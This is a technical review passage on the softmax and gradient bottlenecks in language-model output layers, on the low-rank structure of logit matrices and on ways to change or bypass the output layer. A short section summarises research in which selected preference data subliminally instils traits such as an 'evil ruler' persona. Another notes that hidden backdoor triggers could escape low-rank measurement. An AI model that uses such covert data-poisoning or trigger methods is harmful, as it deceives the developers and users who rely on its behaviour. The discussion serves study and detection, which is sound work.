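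One possible fix is to drop the wrong answers altogether, which increased the model's confidence in correct answers in an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). But wrong answers can help a model explore, so the paper recommends weakening only the harmful tokens in them. Some coupling is harmless. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single DPO step on one pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response, which a developer would usually want.

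Researchers are still working on remedies. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for loss functions that do not drive the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response toward zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tries small changes to the weights and favors those that raise the preferred response's probability and lower the other's. DPO's loss, by contrast, can improve even when both probabilities fall, as long as the gap between them widens.

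### The gradient bottleneck

The limited rank of WWᵀ has another effect on training, which Godey and Artzi call a gradient bottleneck. The logits form a table HWᵀ with one row per context. A small training step changes this table by ΔH Wᵀ + H ΔWᵀ. Each product has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits usually has a much higher rank, so no single step can follow it exactly.

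The proof that the gradient has high rank uses contexts with only one observed continuation, such as "down to", which might always be followed by "earth" in a dataset. In the gradient's row for such a context, the entry for the observed token is negative and all others are positive. Selecting contexts whose observed tokens all differ, and keeping only the columns for those tokens, gives a square matrix. Each row's negative entry is larger in absolute value than the sum of the row's other entries, and such a matrix always has full rank. The rank of the whole gradient is therefore at least the number of tokens that occur as the only continuation of some context, up to a maximum of V − 1.

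A high-rank gradient can still lie mostly along a few directions, so high rank alone does not mean that much is missing. In Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 directions account for 70% of the gradient, though capturing 99.9% takes up to 30,000. A well-chosen W could therefore pass on most of the gradient. But when Godey and Artzi measured trained matrices in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, they found that 95% to 99% of the logit gradient's norm (its length) lies in directions that W cannot pass to the backbone.

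The surviving part also mixes up related tokens. When GPT-2 trains on the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907", the signal for "May" also favors other months, the verbs "Might" and "Must", and the lookalikes "Maya" and "Mayhem". The signal for "1907" also favors nearby years.

### Whether lost gradient means lost learning

A gradient that loses 95% of its norm still keeps 31% of it, and one that loses 99% keeps 14%, because the lost and kept parts are at right angles and their squared norms add up to the squared norm of the whole. A random d-dimensional subspace would keep about √(d/V) of the norm, which is 18% for GPT-2 XL. Trained output layers thus preserve roughly as much of the gradient as a random subspace would.

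The lost part of the gradient consists of exactly those logit changes that no change to h can produce while W stays fixed. The gradient that reaches h is correct, so it still shows which small change to h would lower the loss fastest. W still receives the part that h loses, because each row of W gets an update from its own logit.

Godey and Artzi also found that, on a given batch of text, changing the logits along their own gradient lowered the loss by orders of magnitude more than a change of the same size that went through h. This shows how tightly W constrains the step. But a model that could set its logits freely in each context would only memorize the batch, and what it learned in one context would not help in any other.

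Part of the lost gradient is noise, and discarding that part does no harm. Suppose ten tokens are equally likely in some context and the model gives each a probability of 10%. Its predictions are already correct, but each sample of text contains only one of the ten tokens, so the logit gradient for that sample still has a norm of 0.95. Over many samples, these gradients average to zero. Godey and Artzi's proof for small batches applies to this situation, since it assumes that the model already matches the full dataset closely while each batch contains only one continuation per context.

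### Training runs with narrower output layers

To measure the effect on learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of educational web text. All had the same backbone, with a width of 4,096, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. They limited the rank of the output layer by writing W as a product of two thinner matrices. The scores are weighted averages over several benchmarks.

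| Rank of W | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 41.4 | 43.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 48.9 | 49.4 |

The model with the highest rank reached the final loss of the lowest-rank model after only 700 million tokens, 16 times faster. But the lowest rank was 32, and no current language model has an output layer of that rank. The differences at realistic ranks are much smaller. The rank-4,096 model scored 48.7 after 8.5 billion tokens, about what the rank-1,024 model scored after 11 billion, which suggests a speedup of roughly 1.3 times.

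The experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the gradient, because a lower rank also reduces the number of distributions the model can represent. In an earlier experiment that allows a partial comparison, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024, *Why do small language models underperform?*) froze the backbones of several trained models and trained only new output layers of limited rank. Because the backbones were frozen, a loss of gradient on the way to them could not affect the results. Perplexity became noticeably worse only at ranks below about 1,000, while the models trained from scratch were still improving between ranks 2,048 and 4,096. The gradient may explain this difference, but the two experiments used different models, data and measures. A cleaner test would keep the full W for predictions and restrict only the gradient passed back to the backbone.

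Godey and Artzi tried to separate the two effects with an artificial language, SpamLang, in which every text consists of one symbol repeated 64 times. Two dimensions are enough to represent it, since the model only ever needs to give one token a probability near 100%. They trained a model with a width of 576 on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. With small vocabularies, it learned the language easily at most learning rates. With the largest vocabulary, it did not converge at any learning rate they tried, and it often switched to other symbols after a few repetitions.

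A larger vocabulary also leaves less data for each symbol, which is another possible explanation. The model was trained on 640,000 texts in total, so each symbol appeared in about 625 of them with the smallest vocabulary and in about 5 with the largest. From those texts, the model had to learn which input vector belongs with which output vector. Using the same matrix for input and output should make copying easier, but it made little difference, which is evidence against this explanation. Training for longer in proportion to the vocabulary, or widening h while keeping the vocabulary fixed, would help to settle the question.

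The researchers also tried to preserve more of the gradient without replacing the output layer. They pushed the columns of W toward right angles with each other, added a penalty when the change in the logits diverged from the logit gradient, and sent errors back through a different matrix. All three methods slowed training. The researchers argue that the problem needs a new design, but a more expressive output function is not enough, because the gradient must still fit into the d numbers of h.

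### Ambiguous contexts

Zucchet and colleagues, in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied learning in contexts with k equally likely next tokens. They analyzed the output layer alone, with random hidden states as its input, and asked how many contexts it can store. If W is a sum of one term per context, the logits in each context are the intended ones plus interference from the other contexts. With n contexts, the variance of the interference is about nk/(dV), and storage works as long as this stays well below one. The number of contexts that fit is therefore proportional to

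dV / k

A context with ten plausible tokens takes up as much room as ten contexts with one. Provably, no other choice of W can do much better.

Ambiguity also slows learning down. If W has room to spare and training uses the exact probabilities, the divergence from the correct distribution starts at log(V/k) and at first falls at a rate of 1/k. Late in training it is about k/t, where t is the training time, so at any given time it is about ten times as large for ten plausible tokens as for one. Real training uses one sampled token at a time, which adds noise. The logits of the plausible tokens then keep fluctuating, and the average divergence levels off above zero, by an amount equal to

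(k − 1) / (4k)

when the learning rate is 1, and proportionally less at lower rates. It is zero for a single plausible token and approaches a quarter of a nat for many.

The width d appears in the storage limit but not in the formulas for learning speed and noise, so even an output layer as wide as the vocabulary would learn ambiguous distributions more slowly and less exactly than ones concentrated on a single token.

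Zucchet and colleagues found part of this pattern in their small transformers, but not the slow start, perhaps because even the shortest run had already passed it. More parameters or more training improved predictions about equally in all contexts, while a wider hidden state helped mainly in ambiguous ones. Training on the exact probabilities instead of sampled tokens also helped mainly in ambiguous contexts. This removed noise without changing the output layer, so poor predictions in ambiguous contexts don't by themselves indicate a bottleneck.

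The researchers also compared OLMo-2 1B with the 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, which they used as a stand-in for the unknown true distribution. Among contexts with similar estimated frequency, the two models' predictions differed more when more tokens were plausible. This comparison is approximate because the larger model also makes errors.

### Small models that got worse during training

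The output layer may also have harmed training in an earlier set of models, Pythia, whose developers released many intermediate versions. Godey and colleagues found that the models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training, even on text from their own training data. Pythia-160M's accuracy on one benchmark of science questions fell from a peak of 79.6% to 73.4% by the end of training. On average, the small models' final loss was 8% higher than expected from the trend among larger models.

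The output layers changed at about the same time. The singular values of W became more equal until W used nearly all directions to the same extent. Then a single direction suddenly dominated, and in the smallest models the final hidden states for different contexts became much more alike. The larger models showed no such collapse.

Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to a hidden state too narrow for the distributions of natural language. As evidence, they took tables of how often each token follows each sequence of four tokens and approximated them with tables of lower rank. A rank of one or two thousand halved the error, but the error became negligible only above 10,000. These tables contained probabilities, while the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities, so these ranks don't translate directly into a required width. The link between the collapse and the decline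 is also a correlation within one family of models. The researchers point out that OPT-125m, a model of similar size from Meta, does not have strongly aligned final hidden states. Most current models, including small ones with a width of 2,560, are well above the width of 1,000 at which the researchers saw problems.

### Representable and learnable

Depending on the loss, training may not reach a distribution that the output layer can produce. In the example with "No", "Never" and "Yes", the hidden state (8.3, 3.3) gives "No" a probability of almost 99%. If W stays fixed, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" does not reach this distribution, because it moves h along (1, −1) until "Yes" has nearly all the probability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "No", with the same W and initial hidden state, reaches it because it moves h toward the vector for "No" and away from the current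 average of the output vectors, weighted by their tokens' probabilities.

If training fails to produce a behavior, a developer can check whether the output matrix W is the cause before replacing it. With W fixed, the cross-entropy is a convex function of the final hidden state h, so a standard optimizer can find the best h for any target distribution without using the backbone. If that h gives the right probabilities, the developer can change the data, the loss or the amount of training. If it doesn't, more training of the backbone cannot help, and W or the logits have to change.

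## From single tokens to whole responses

The softmax bottleneck limits the distribution over the next token, but most behaviors take many tokens to show. Generating several tokens can overcome some of the limits of a single step, because the model computes a new hidden state each time, but it also gives small errors more chances to add up.

### Expressing the same thing with other tokens

If the vectors for king, queen, man and woman form an exact parallelogram, no hidden state can make "king" and "woman" the two most likely next words. A model can still write about a jester who bows to either a king or a woman. It could write "ruler" instead of "king", if the vector for "ruler" lies elsewhere, or make the choice one word earlier, between "his" (followed by "king") and "the" (followed by "woman").

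In principle, a model can express any message using only two tokens. If their vectors are the ends of an edge of the convex hull, then for any desired odds between the two tokens, some hidden state produces those odds and makes all other tokens negligible, even when d = 2. A sequence of ten such tokens works like a ten-digit binary number, so it can distinguish 1,024 messages. By setting the odds at each step according to the tokens so far, the model can approximate any probability distribution over these messages as closely as desired. The bottleneck therefore matters most when the form of the answer is fixed, for instance when a program expects a one-token label.

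### Mixtures from intermediate text

Even a one-token answer can escape the limit if the model writes something else first. Suppose it samples some intermediate text z after the prompt x and then gives its answer y. Over many runs, the answer has the distribution

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) p(y | x, z)

This is a mixture of softmaxes, weighted by the probabilities of the intermediate texts. Some output layers compute such a mixture in a single step, but here ordinary sampling produces it.

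In the three-token model with the vectors −1, 0 and 1, no single hidden state gives "cold", "warm" and "hot" the probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. A fair coin flip between two hidden states does:

| Coin | h | cold | warm | hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | −2.185 | 88.9% | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| Heads | 2.185 | 1.1% | 10.0% | 88.9% |
| Average | | 45.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% |

The value 2.185 is a rounded solution of exp(h) + exp(−h) = 9. The exact solution gives "warm" a probability of 1/10. The model can flip the coin with its own three tokens. It sets h to 0, which makes all three equally likely, and writes tokens until it produces "cold" or "hot". This takes 1.5 tokens on average. The last token written then determines h for the answer.

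The coin also gives a developer a new way to control the answer. If the developer adds a vector that multiplies the odds of "cold" against "hot" by nine, and adds it only during the coin flip, the answer's distribution becomes about 80% "cold", 10% "warm" and 10% "hot". The share of "warm" does not change. With a single hidden state, by contrast, "warm" has a probability of 10% only at the two values of h in the table.

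However, like any mixture of softmaxes, this one cannot raise the maximum probability of a token inside the convex hull. In this model, a mixture can produce a distribution exactly when the probability of "warm" is at most the geometric mean of the other two tokens' probabilities, so it cannot make "warm" the answer 90% of the time. Greedy decoding removes the mixture because the model writes the same intermediate text every time.

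Language models are often poor at flipping such coins when they answer directly. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can describe a fair coin correctly but produce biased flips, and that the bias depends on the prompt's wording. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions and found practical consequences. For example, models writing multiple-choice questions favored certain positions for the correct answer, even when told to use all positions equally. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found similar failures in newer models such as Gemini-3.0-Pro. When the options were "up", "down", "left", "right" and "fire", in that order, models tended to pick "left" and "right".

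The output layer is unlikely to cause these failures. A typical W can easily give five tokens equal probability, so it is more likely that the backbone computes the wrong h.

Intermediate text can help here too. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) describes String Seed of Thought, a method by Misaki and Akiba in which the model first writes a random string and then computes its answer from it. In theory, the error shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer. For example, suppose a model's coin flips are independent but come up heads 60% of the time. The number of heads in five flips is even 49.98% of the time, so an answer based on whether it is even or odd is almost perfectly fair. In tests with a small set of possible answers, reasoning models came close to the quality of a computer's random number generator.

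### How errors add up

The probability of a response is a product of next-token probabilities, so errors in their logarithms add up. The KL divergence between the true distribution over responses and the model's distribution is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over responses drawn from the true distribution.

Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and one in twenty is a choice like the one between a freezing and a scalding shower, where the three-token model loses 0.15 nats. The total loss is 50 × 0.15, or 7.5 nats, so the model gives a typical true response only about 1/1,800 of its true probability.

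The errors may not be noticeable. If each of the 50 choices is between harmless ways of wording something, they make each exact response less likely without making the text worse. A behavior's probability is the sum of the probabilities of many responses, and such errors can leave that sum almost unchanged.

But a small error per token does not guarantee a small change in the behavior of whole responses. By Pinsker's inequality, a total divergence D can shift the probability of any behavior by at most √(D/2). To guarantee a shift of no more than 10 percentage points, the total must be at most 0.02 nats. In a response of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00002 nats per token, which no practical language model achieves.

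Errors do the most damage when a behavior depends on every step. If a model writes a forbidden word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each step, a 2,000-token response has an 18% chance of containing it. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a probability of about 1 in 200,000 per step. A vector that lowers the word's odds by a factor of 20 in every context would be enough, but any off-target change it causes would also have 2,000 chances to affect the response.

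### The extended logit matrix

A model's responses could in principle vary in vastly more ways than its next-token distributions. Whether they do is an empirical question, which Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied without looking inside the network. They defined the extended logit matrix, a table with one row for each prompt x and one column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token v. The entry is the logit of v after the prompt and the continuation, minus the average logit of all tokens there:

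L(x; f, v) = log p(v | x, f) − (1/V) Σ_u log p(u | x, f)

Subtracting the average removes log Z, which is not a linear function of the hidden state. If the table has a column for every possible continuation, each prompt's row contains everything needed to generate responses to it. If the table had low rank, the logits at every later step would be a linear function of a short list of numbers for each prompt.

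The full table is far too large to compute, so the researchers sampled parts of it. They took up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, most no longer than a sentence or two, from different passages of text. They ran the model on every combination, so a prompt about an airfield might precede a continuation about a singer. For each continuation, they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model gives the highest probability after that continuation alone. The largest tables had about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. In smaller tables, keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results.

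The experiments used five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, code, mathematics and general web pages.

### The power law

The singular values of these tables, which measure their extent along successive dimensions, roughly followed a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open research model, and slightly above 0.5 in most other cases. In a random table of the same size, the singular values would all be similar to one another.

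The threshold of 0.5 matters because the total squared size of the table is the sum of the squared singular values, and the i-th squared singular value is proportional to i^(−2α). If α is above 0.5, this sum stays finite however large the table gets, so the rank needed for a given relative error doesn't have to grow with the table. If α is below 0.5, the sum grows without limit, and a small relative error requires a rank that grows in proportion to the table's size.

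The fixed rank could still be enormous. With α = 0.536, the relative error shrinks in proportion to r^(−0.036), where r is the rank, so halving the error means multiplying the rank by roughly 200 million. The conclusion would also reverse if α fell below 0.5 for much larger tables. Golowich and colleagues describe α as essentially the same for tables of different sizes, but note that it tends to fall slightly as the tables grow.

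Squared error is a poor guide to the quality of predictions, so the researchers also converted the approximate logits to probabilities and measured their average KL divergence from the model's own predictions. For OLMo-7b, this divergence also fell roughly as a power of the rank for ranks from 5 to 500, with a similar pattern in tables with as few as a sixteenth as many entries.

Training creates this structure. In OLMo-1b before training, α was about 0.374, and the divergence followed no consistent power law as the tables grew. Early in training, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply, then rose slowly toward its final value. Nobody has yet explained this pattern.

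### Why the single-token bottleneck does not explain it

The columns for a single continuation form an ordinary table of next-token logits, so their rank is at most d. But each continuation leads to different hidden states, which the backbone could compute in unrelated ways. With F continuations, the rank of the whole table could therefore be as high as F × d, if the table has enough rows.

A model with d = 1 illustrates this. The token "yes" has the vector 1 and "no" has the vector −1. Each prompt contains a password, and each continuation repeats a password. The model outputs whether the two match by setting h to 3 if they do and −3 if they don't. The table for any one continuation has rank 1. But with 1,000 passwords, each prompt gets a "yes" for a different continuation, and the whole table has rank 1,000. The approximately low rank of real models therefore depends on what their backbones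 compute and does not follow from a narrow W alone.

### Generating text from other prompts

If the rank is low, the row for one prompt should be close to a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. Golowich and colleagues tested this by generating text from such a sum. They chose a target prompt from Wikipedia and 40,000 other prompts. They then fitted a weight c_i for each of the other prompts so that the weighted sum of their rows matched the target's row across 10,000 continuations.

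To generate a response, they ran OLMo-1b on each of the other prompts followed by the response so far, multiplied the logits by the weights, added them up and applied the softmax:

p(v) ∝ exp(Σ_i c_i L(x_i; f, v))

Here f is the response so far. The model never receives the target prompt during this process, so all information about the prompt has to come from the weights.

In one version, the other prompts were ordinary Wikipedia excerpts. In another, the researchers shuffled the tokens among all the prompts and did the same with the continuations used to fit the weights, turning both into nonsense. They generated five 15-token responses for each of 50 targets. The table shows the total divergence from the model's own predictions, in nats, as reported in the 2026 conference version of Golowich and colleagues' paper.

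| Method | Ordinary prompts | Shuffled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fitted on 10,000 continuations | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| Weighted sum, fitted on the next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b seeing only the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| OLMo-1b from an earlier stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |

Weights fitted only on the next token worked well for the first token of the response but much worse for later tokens. A single next-token distribution therefore does not show the relations among prompts that matter for whole responses. With shuffled prompts, the text was less natural but still drew on the target. For example, when the target was about an Oklahoma radio station, one response mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa.

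The approximation is far from exact. Its 2.85 nats over 15 tokens is 0.19 nats per token, more than the three-token model loses on the shower. The approximation generally became more accurate later in a response, probably because the text written so far matters more than the prompt by then. Fitting the weights required the model's outputs for the target prompt followed by each of the 10,000 continuations, so the experiment shows linear relations among known rows but does not predict an unknown one.

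If a weighted sum of rows nearly cancels for ordinary continuations, it usually does for nonsense ones too. These relations are partly a property of the text itself. Different trained models share many of them, but they share far fewer with an untrained model.

### An equivalent recurrent model

A model whose table has rank at most r is equivalent to a much simpler model that keeps a state s of r numbers. The simpler model computes its logits as Bs, and after writing token v it replaces s with A_v s. B and the matrices A_v may differ from one position to the next, but the only nonlinear step is the softmax.

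The equivalence holds because the row of any prompt is a weighted sum of the rows of r suitable prompts of the same length. The state s holds the weights. Adding a token v to each of the r prompts gives r longer prompts, whose rows are in turn weighted sums of the rows of r suitable prompts of the new length, and A_v contains these weights. Golowich and colleagues also prove the converse.

In this recurrent model, adding a steering vector δ to the state at the end of the prompt changes the logits after any partial response f by exactly B A_f δ, where A_f is the product of the matrices for the tokens in f. This change depends on f but not on the prompt. The vector can therefore favor "B" as the first letter without favoring it again as the second, which a fixed bias on each token cannot do. But it still multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by the same factor for harmful and harmless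 requests.

This state is not the hidden state of a transformer. In a transformer, a vector added at an earlier layer can affect those two requests differently. The recurrent model describes real models only as well as the low-rank approximation does.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows that an algorithm can efficiently learn an approximately low-rank model if it can query the model's logits after any text. Learning from samples alone is probably infeasible in general, because even rank-2 models can encode a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. The algorithm's guarantee requires the approximation error to fall much faster with rank than it does in practice. For OLMo2-1b, the error at rank r is proportional to about r^(−0.1), so halving it takes roughly a thousand times the rank. Still, a simplified version of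 the algorithm, applied to a small model trained on children's stories, produced a rank-4,000 model that writes readable but clumsy sentences.

### What low rank suggests for control

If the extended logit matrix has approximately low rank, behavior over whole responses has relatively few main directions of variation. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, apply this idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers put before a conversation. They assume that

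log P(y | x, s) ≈ ψ(x, y) · φ(s)

where s is now the system prompt, φ(s) is a vector for it and ψ(x, y) is a vector for a prompt and response. The effect of "Respond in Spanish" is then a direction, φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ stands for an empty system prompt. They suggest thinking of about 10,000 dimensions. This is only a rough guide, since a table with 10,000 rows cannot have a higher rank anyway.

In this picture, a training example can push a model toward a behavior that the example never mentions. Suppose that the examples' vectors have length 1 and random directions in 10,000 dimensions. A typical vector extends only about 0.01 along the direction of the target behavior, but the 5% that extend furthest average about 0.02. The sum of 10,000 vectors from that top 5% extends about 200 along the target direction and only about 100 in all others combined, because the random parts mostly cancel.

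Aden-Ali and colleagues used this to select pairs from ordinary preference data, keeping those for which a system prompt most increased the model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. Training on pairs selected for Spanish made a model respond in Spanish without the system prompt, even though none of the pairs contained Spanish. The method also worked for an animal preference and an "evil ruler" persona, and the effects carried over to other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that such training strengthens the targeted trait, both in the model used to select the data and in four others.

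These results fit the low-rank picture but do not prove it. In lecture notes on the work, Syla and Li (2026) write that this picture also requires fine-tuning to change mainly the model's default vector φ(∅), while the vectors ψ(x, y) stay nearly fixed and similar across models. The transfer between models could also occur without a low rank overall, if the models merely share many associations between wording and traits.

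*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) offers separate evidence that effects on whole responses can add up linearly. The paper measures how repeating the prompt, appending "Let's think step by step." or doing both changes the log-probabilities of fixed responses in 552 models. The sum of the separate changes predicted the combined change with a median relative error of 6.2%. However, the error is relative to a quantity that also includes how far each model is from the average model, which can make the error look smaller. The paper also tests only these two edits, and small changes to almost any smooth system roughly add up.

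### Rare behaviors

An approximation can be good on average and still miss the behavior a developer cares about most. In the password example with 1,000 passwords, a table with "no" in every entry has rank 1 and is right for 999 of every 1,000 combinations, but it misses every match. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave would have the same structure. One rare combination of prompt and continuation would raise the table's rank by one, but leaving it out would barely increase the average error.

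The measurements so far would probably not detect such a behavior. Golowich and colleagues kept the 50 tokens most likely to follow each continuation when it had no prompt before it, so the table usually omits a token that becomes likely only because of a particular prompt. Their check with random tokens would rarely include such a token either. The prompts came from encyclopedias, papers, code and web pages, not from conversations in which a model might refuse or flatter.

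The learning algorithms' guarantees cover only the total error in the probabilities of responses, because part of a table's rank can come from sequences too rare for any efficient algorithm to find. If that error is at most 1%, the learned model could still never show a behavior that the original shows in 1% of its responses.

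## Changing the output layer or editing its logits

To reach a next-token distribution that the unembedding matrix W rules out, a developer has to change W, edit the resulting logits, or build a different output layer. Some of these options require almost no extra computation, while others multiply the training time.

### New vectors for some tokens

Editing or retraining W changes which distributions are reachable. But the hidden state still has only d coordinates, so the reachable set still has at most d dimensions, and an edit that makes some distributions reachable usually makes others unreachable.

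In the four-token model of tea, coffee, water and juice, moving the vector for juice from (0.5, 0) to (2, 2) takes it out of the triangle of the other three, so juice can now be the most likely token. At h = (1, 1), it has a probability of 79%. But the four vectors now form a quadrilateral with tea and coffee at opposite corners, and a new relation holds in every context:

p(tea)² × p(coffee)² = p(juice)³ × p(water)

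When tea and coffee are equally likely, the edited model can give each at most 27%, whereas the original could give each almost 50%. Garcia's new digit vectors had a similar side effect in a real model, harming addition while improving counting.

### Biases and masks

A logit bias is a number that the software adds to one token's logit before the softmax. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* that OpenAI's API has a parameter for this. A developer can choose all V biases directly, whereas a last-layer steering vector has only d numbers with which to set them.

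In the email example, the model gave "Hello" 83.1%, "Hi" 11.2%, "Thanks" 1.5% and "Welcome" 4.1%. Adding 2 to the logit of "Hi" and subtracting 2 from that of "Hello" swaps their probabilities and leaves those of "Thanks" and "Welcome" unchanged. No hidden state can produce this result, because with this W, changing the odds between the two greetings also changes the odds between the other two words. In any single context, the right logit biases can turn the model's distribution into any other that gives every word a nonzero probability.

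However, if the biases are the same in every context, they also multiply the odds of "Hi" over "Hello" by 55 in formal letters, as a fixed steering vector would.

A mask sets the logits of some tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of exactly zero and leaves the ratios among the remaining tokens unchanged. In the original four-token model, masking juice lets the model give tea, coffee and water one third each, at h = 0. Masking everything except juice gives juice a probability of one, even though it is unargmaxable. In the jester's context, masking "queen" and "man" would remove the constraint that the parallelogram places on "king" and "woman", but a permanent mask would also stop the model from producing "queen" and "man" in any other text. A mask can change with the context if a program can work out which tokens are allowed, for example from the grammar of a programming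 language. No simple program can do this for behavior such as refusal, so the developer needs another model to compute the biases.

### Adding the difference between two other models

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, get such biases from a pair of small models, one fine-tuned for the desired behavior and one not. At each step, all three models read the same text, and the software adds the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's:

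logits = Wh + α (W₊h₊ − W₋h₋)

The plus sign marks the tuned small model, the minus sign marks the untuned one, and α sets the strength (1 in the main experiments). The sum equals the output of a single output layer applied to the three concatenated hidden states, so its rank can be as high as the three widths combined. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and two 7-billion-parameter helpers, that limit is 8,192 + 4,096 + 4,096 = 16,384, about half the vocabulary of 32,000.

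The researchers used the chat version of the 7B model as the tuned helper. All scores are percentages, and lower is better only on ToxiGen.

| Test | 70B, untuned | 7B, tuned | 70B with the helpers | 70B, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate on open-ended instructions) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (arithmetic word problems) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (toxic responses) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
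| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that the method closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models, ranging from 53% on arithmetic to over 100% on open-ended TruthfulQA. On AlpacaFarm, the small tuned model alone did nearly as well. For programming, adding the large model usually did not improve on the small code model alone.

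The method can make very unlikely tokens likely. After the researchers fine-tuned the small model on worked solutions that put four hash signs before the final answer, the large model used this format in more than 99.7% of its responses, although only the small model had been trained on it.

The directly tuned 70B model has an ordinary output layer with a width of 8,192, and it scored as well or better on four of the five tests, so these results do not show that the extra output dimensions matter. The method's practical advantage is that it works without training the large model or even having its weights. However, it requires the large model's logits and runs two more models for every token. OpenAI revealed only the five highest log-probabilities for GPT-3.5, so Liu and colleagues could apply the method only to multiple-choice questions, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

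Zhang and colleagues used the same formula to make a model reason at length. Their target, Qwen2.5-32B, averaged 35.0% on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 33.1%. Adding the small model's logit difference raised the target's average to 42.5%. Two fully fine-tuned models of the target's size reached 51.7% and 60.2%.

The formula requires all the models to share a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues got around this by matching each token to the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) instead converts the models' token predictions into predictions of single bytes. With this method, a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama-3.1-8B.

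### Mixture of softmaxes

Other researchers have replaced the output layer itself. In the mixture of softmaxes by Yang and colleagues, K small layers each turn the backbone's output into a hidden state h_k. All K hidden states go through the same W and a softmax, and the model averages the results:

p(v) = Σ_k π_k exp(w_v · h_k) / Σ_u exp(w_u · h_k)

The weights π_k add up to one, and the model computes them for each context. With hidden states of −2.185 and 2.185 and equal weights, the three-token model gives "cold", "warm" and "hot" the correct probabilities of 45%, 10% and 45% in one step, without first writing out a coin flip.

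The averaging has to come after the softmax. Averaging the logits is the same as averaging the hidden states, since Σ π_k (w_v · h_k) = w_v · (Σ π_k h_k). The model would then still have an ordinary softmax. Yang and colleagues trained the logit-averaging version as a control. The table gives test perplexities on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2.

| Output layer | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
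| Ordinary softmax | 58.95 | 65.40 |
| Average of hidden states | 57.55 | 65.98 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 55.97 | 63.33 |

On the Penn Treebank, almost half of the improvement came from a design that does not raise the rank limit, but that design did not help on WikiText-2.

At the same batch size, a mixture of 15 softmaxes took 1.9 times as long to train as a single softmax on the Penn Treebank and 2.5 times as long on WikiText-2. With each model's best settings on a single GPU, the mixture took 6.4 times as long on WikiText-2, because it needs so much memory that the researchers had to split up the batches.

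With today's vocabularies, the mixture would add a lot of computation even in a very large model. For each token, gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters, including the 0.58 billion in W. With 15 softmaxes, it would multiply by W 15 times, raising the computation per token to about 2.6 times its present level.

### Bending the logits

A cheaper way past the rank limit is to pass every logit through the same nonlinear function f before the softmax. Sigsoftmax, the method by Kanai and colleagues that multiplies the exponential by a sigmoid, is equivalent to using

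f(z) = 2z − log(1 + exp(z))

This function has a slope near 2 for very negative logits and near 1 for very positive ones. Ganea and colleagues let the model learn f during training, as a rising chain of 100,000 straight segments. They saw no significant improvement from sigsoftmax, but their learned function helped a little:

| Output layer | Penn Treebank: perplexity | Penn Treebank: seconds per pass over the data | WikiText-2: perplexity | WikiText-2: seconds per pass |
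|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 58.37 | 60 | 65.22 | 120 |
| Learned function | 57.25 | 70 | 64.86 | 150 |
| Mixture of 15 softmaxes | 56.43 | 150 | 63.33 | 550 |
| Mixture with learned function | 56.02 | 220 | not tested | not tested |

According to the paper, the mixture takes several orders of magnitude more compute than the ordinary softmax, but in these timings it took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long.

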